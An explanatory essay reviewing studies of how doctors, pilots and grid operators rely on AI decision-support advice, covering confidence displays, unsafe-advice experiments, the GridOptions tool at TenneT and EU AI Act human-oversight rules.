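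The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped may include reasonable decisions as well as disuse, since a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one and the doctor may have had an equally good plan. But the rate would matter a great deal if unsafe advice were rare. If 100 of every 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. A hospital might well respond by making the advice harder to stop.

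Advice can also influence a doctor who rejects it. The researchers calculated how far each doctor moved towards the recommended dose:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

The share of the way that doctors moved from their initial dose towards the AI's recommended dose did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Since the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' initial doses, the same share can mean a much larger change. For example, if a doctor starts with a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, the dose rises by 0.01 if the advice is 0.15 and by 0.08 if it is 0.50. Festor and colleagues measured these same average changes after safe and unsafe advice, respectively. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most tended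 to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught some of these changes.

Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% of cases before the advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" then argued for letting the machine go ahead. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

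The screen also showed four explanations. One described how much higher the recommended action's value was than that of the alternatives, the closest any of these medical studies came to showing an agent's own confidence. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, and the sample was too small to tell whether that was more than chance. The doctors also did not look back at the charts more often. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from their medical knowledge, which a grid operator could do only if the danger were equally visible to her.

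In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined whether the real AI Clinician gives unsafe advice. They defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the agent against them. This kind of check covers only hazards someone has thought to define, and it doesn't include how doctors respond to the advice.

### Pilots with a changing confidence display

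The best evidence that a confidence display helps professionals is twenty years old and comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid, not trained by reinforcement learning, that helps pilots detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current performance.

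Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't produce the result they wanted, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The first two results come from observing the pilots' reliance as they flew. The accuracy estimates reflect the pilots' trust calibration and don't establish how well the displayed confidence matched outcomes.

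The reversals are the most useful finding for an operator who acts over many steps. Most laboratory experiments end with one decision to accept or reject a recommendation, but a pilot who follows bad advice can notice that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else. A sudden drop in the confidence figure gives the pilot a reason to suspect the current recommendation in particular, which an overall reliability figure does not.

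That benefit requires the display to change at the right moments, and it wouldn't if the agent were equally confident in common and rare states. Pilots also learn within seconds whether a response to ice is working, while the effects of a switching action on a grid may take hours to appear.

### A contingency recommender and one engineer

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is the most detailed published account of someone using a machine-learning recommender for grid problems, but it has only one participant. It describes a test of ACAT, an early prototype that suggests what to do if the loss of one line or transformer would push the grid outside its limits. ACAT, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, combines a neural network trained on simulated grid conditions with an algorithm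 that searches for corrective actions.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. Over three days in a replica control room, he solved seven problems on a simulated grid, both with and without ACAT's advice, which appeared as text on a large screen. The researchers logged his actions, measured his heart rate and gave him questionnaires, so they could observe his reliance as well as ask about it. They did not test ACAT's calibration.

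He mostly ignored the advice. In five of the seven problems he rated his trust in ACAT between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, about a point below his trust in the written procedures. His reasons were practical:

- ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name.
- It often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort. He solved every problem without doing so.
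- It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants, both of which are common remedies.
- He hadn't used it enough to know how reliable it was.

The researchers call this disuse. If disuse means only rejecting correct recommendations, it's doubtful how much of this behavior qualifies. The researchers didn't score ACAT's recommendations separately, and an engineer who avoids blackouts without cutting anyone off has good reason to reject advice to cut people off. A calibrated confidence figure would have addressed his last complaint but none of the others.

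The advice seems to have helped with one problem. The researchers scored how much he changed the grid to solve it (lower is better), and he scored 369 without ACAT and 182 with it. But he had already solved that problem once, and he scored 285 when he repeated it without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the gain. He also took almost twice as long with ACAT as on his first attempt without it (918 seconds against 468), and his trust in ACAT stayed low.

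The operator's own confidence caused one of the clearest errors. In another problem, he found a complete solution in the practice simulation but was very sure that fewer actions would be enough. He carried out only some of them on the main system, which left part of the grid outside its limits. ACAT's advice was available at the time. An agent's confidence figure can't prevent that kind of mistake unless operators also check their own plans.

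The study included only one engineer, so it can't show how grid operators in general would respond. It is better evidence of how much can go wrong before calibration matters.

### One recommendation or several

Designers sometimes offer several options, hoping that people will think for themselves instead of simply accepting or rejecting one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 critical-care doctors in the United States. Their system, which is not a reinforcement-learning agent, finds the 100 most similar situations in past records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends whichever of twelve treatments had the lowest share of deaths.

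The researchers first used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate how patients would have fared under the AI's advice. Overall, the advice scored significantly better than the treatments doctors had chosen. It lost that advantage in complex cases, where the plausible treatments differed widely or the patient had abnormal results in many organ systems. In those cases, its estimated value was slightly lower than the doctors', though not significantly so. Severity of illness alone did not have this effect. Like an ECE, the overall average hid weaker performance in some cases, here the ones where doctors most wanted help.

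Some of this weakness may be another instance of the optimizer's curse. With a hundred patients spread over twelve treatments, each treatment has about eight patients. A treatment with a true death rate of 20% has a 17% chance of showing no deaths among eight patients, and the system would then rank it as the safest. This is a guess, because the evaluation measured the value of the advice and not the calibration of the estimated death rates.

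For the experiment, the researchers wrote up six complex cases, and five specialists rated every possible treatment in advance. Each doctor decided on four to six of the cases, with advice on all but one. The advice came in one of three forms:

| Advice shown | Best-rated treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
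| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. Its advantages over no advice (p = 0.077) and over options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance. But the results give no sign that several options protect people from bad advice better than one does.

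Doctors shown a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself because they often changed it. The system's treatments form a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, so the researchers could count how often doctors chose a neighbouring treatment, one step from the recommendation. Doctors adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But the share choosing a neighbouring treatment rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was.

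Sivaraman and colleagues think that surprising advice made doctors reconsider the case, but only seven of the 158 doctors who left comments mentioned this, so the direct support is thin. The benefit also depends on where the best treatment lies. In these six cases, the neighbours of a poor recommendation were often good choices, so moving part of the way towards it helped. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, moving part of the way towards an unsafe dose was a mistake. Compromise may work even less well for switching actions on a grid, because carrying out half of a plan can be worse than carrying out none of it.

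Several doctors who saw options to consider disliked them. One wrote: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

The GridOptions tool at TenneT, the Dutch grid company, takes the idea of several options much further. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how its first version prepares a plan for the next day on part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations:

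1. It takes the forecast of supply and demand and calculates the load on every line for all the relevant ways of connecting the substations, using a fast approximation.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for long periods.
3. It combines them into schedules for the whole day, each of which strikes a different balance between low loads and little switching.
4. It groups similar schedules and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
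5. It recalculates these with the full simulation software that the operators already use.

This takes about an hour. The operator then sees, for each part of the day, the highest line load in normal operation and after the loss of any one component, along with how much switching each schedule needs. The comparison includes schedules the operators already know.

GridOptions uses no reinforcement learning, and operators keep full control when using it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that giving evidence for and against a range of options "mitigates issues of over and under-reliance". They base this claim on the tool's design rather than on a trial, and the sepsis experiment gives some reason to doubt it. But the doctors in that experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, while grid planners have an evening, and GridOptions shows the predicted consequences of each option instead of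 a bare list.

Because the tool shows no confidence figure, it can't mislead operators with a miscalibrated one, and they can check a predicted line load against the real one the next day. But the predicted loads are still uncertain. Suppose the highest predicted load is 92% of the limit under one schedule and 97% under another, and the forecast typically misses by 5 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of an overload at that moment is about 5% for the first schedule and 27% for the second. An operator who sees only the predicted loads has to work out these chances herself, which she can do only if she knows how wrong the forecasts tend to be.

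Because the search chooses from thousands of arrangements, it is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Step 5 recalculates the finalists with the full simulation, which removes much of the bias that comes from the fast approximation. It can't remove errors in the forecast, because both calculations use the same forecast. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on observations of control-room work at TenneT, reports that when actual conditions differ from the forecast, operators have to search for remedies across many separate systems. A plan made the evening before is least reliable in those same conditions.

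The tool has been used in the control room, but measuring reliance on it requires data on how often operators choose its schedules, how often they change them, and how the results compare with their own plans. TenneT could collect much of this from its logs. Koster describes the support as one-directional because operators cannot question the tool's suggestions or respond to them. The British system operator NESO found that such tools are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, which helps explain why field evidence is so scarce.

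### EU rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity and those in many medical devices. Whether a purely advisory grid tool counts as a safety component depends on its intended purpose. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

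When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as electricity supply and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The Act sets no standard for calibration and doesn't require a confidence figure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider the existing rules too general for critical infrastructure and call for more specialised ones. A test of what overseers do with wrong advice would be a useful addition. The doctors in the simulated ward had every power of oversight that the Act describes, but would still have let about one in six unsafe doses go ahead.
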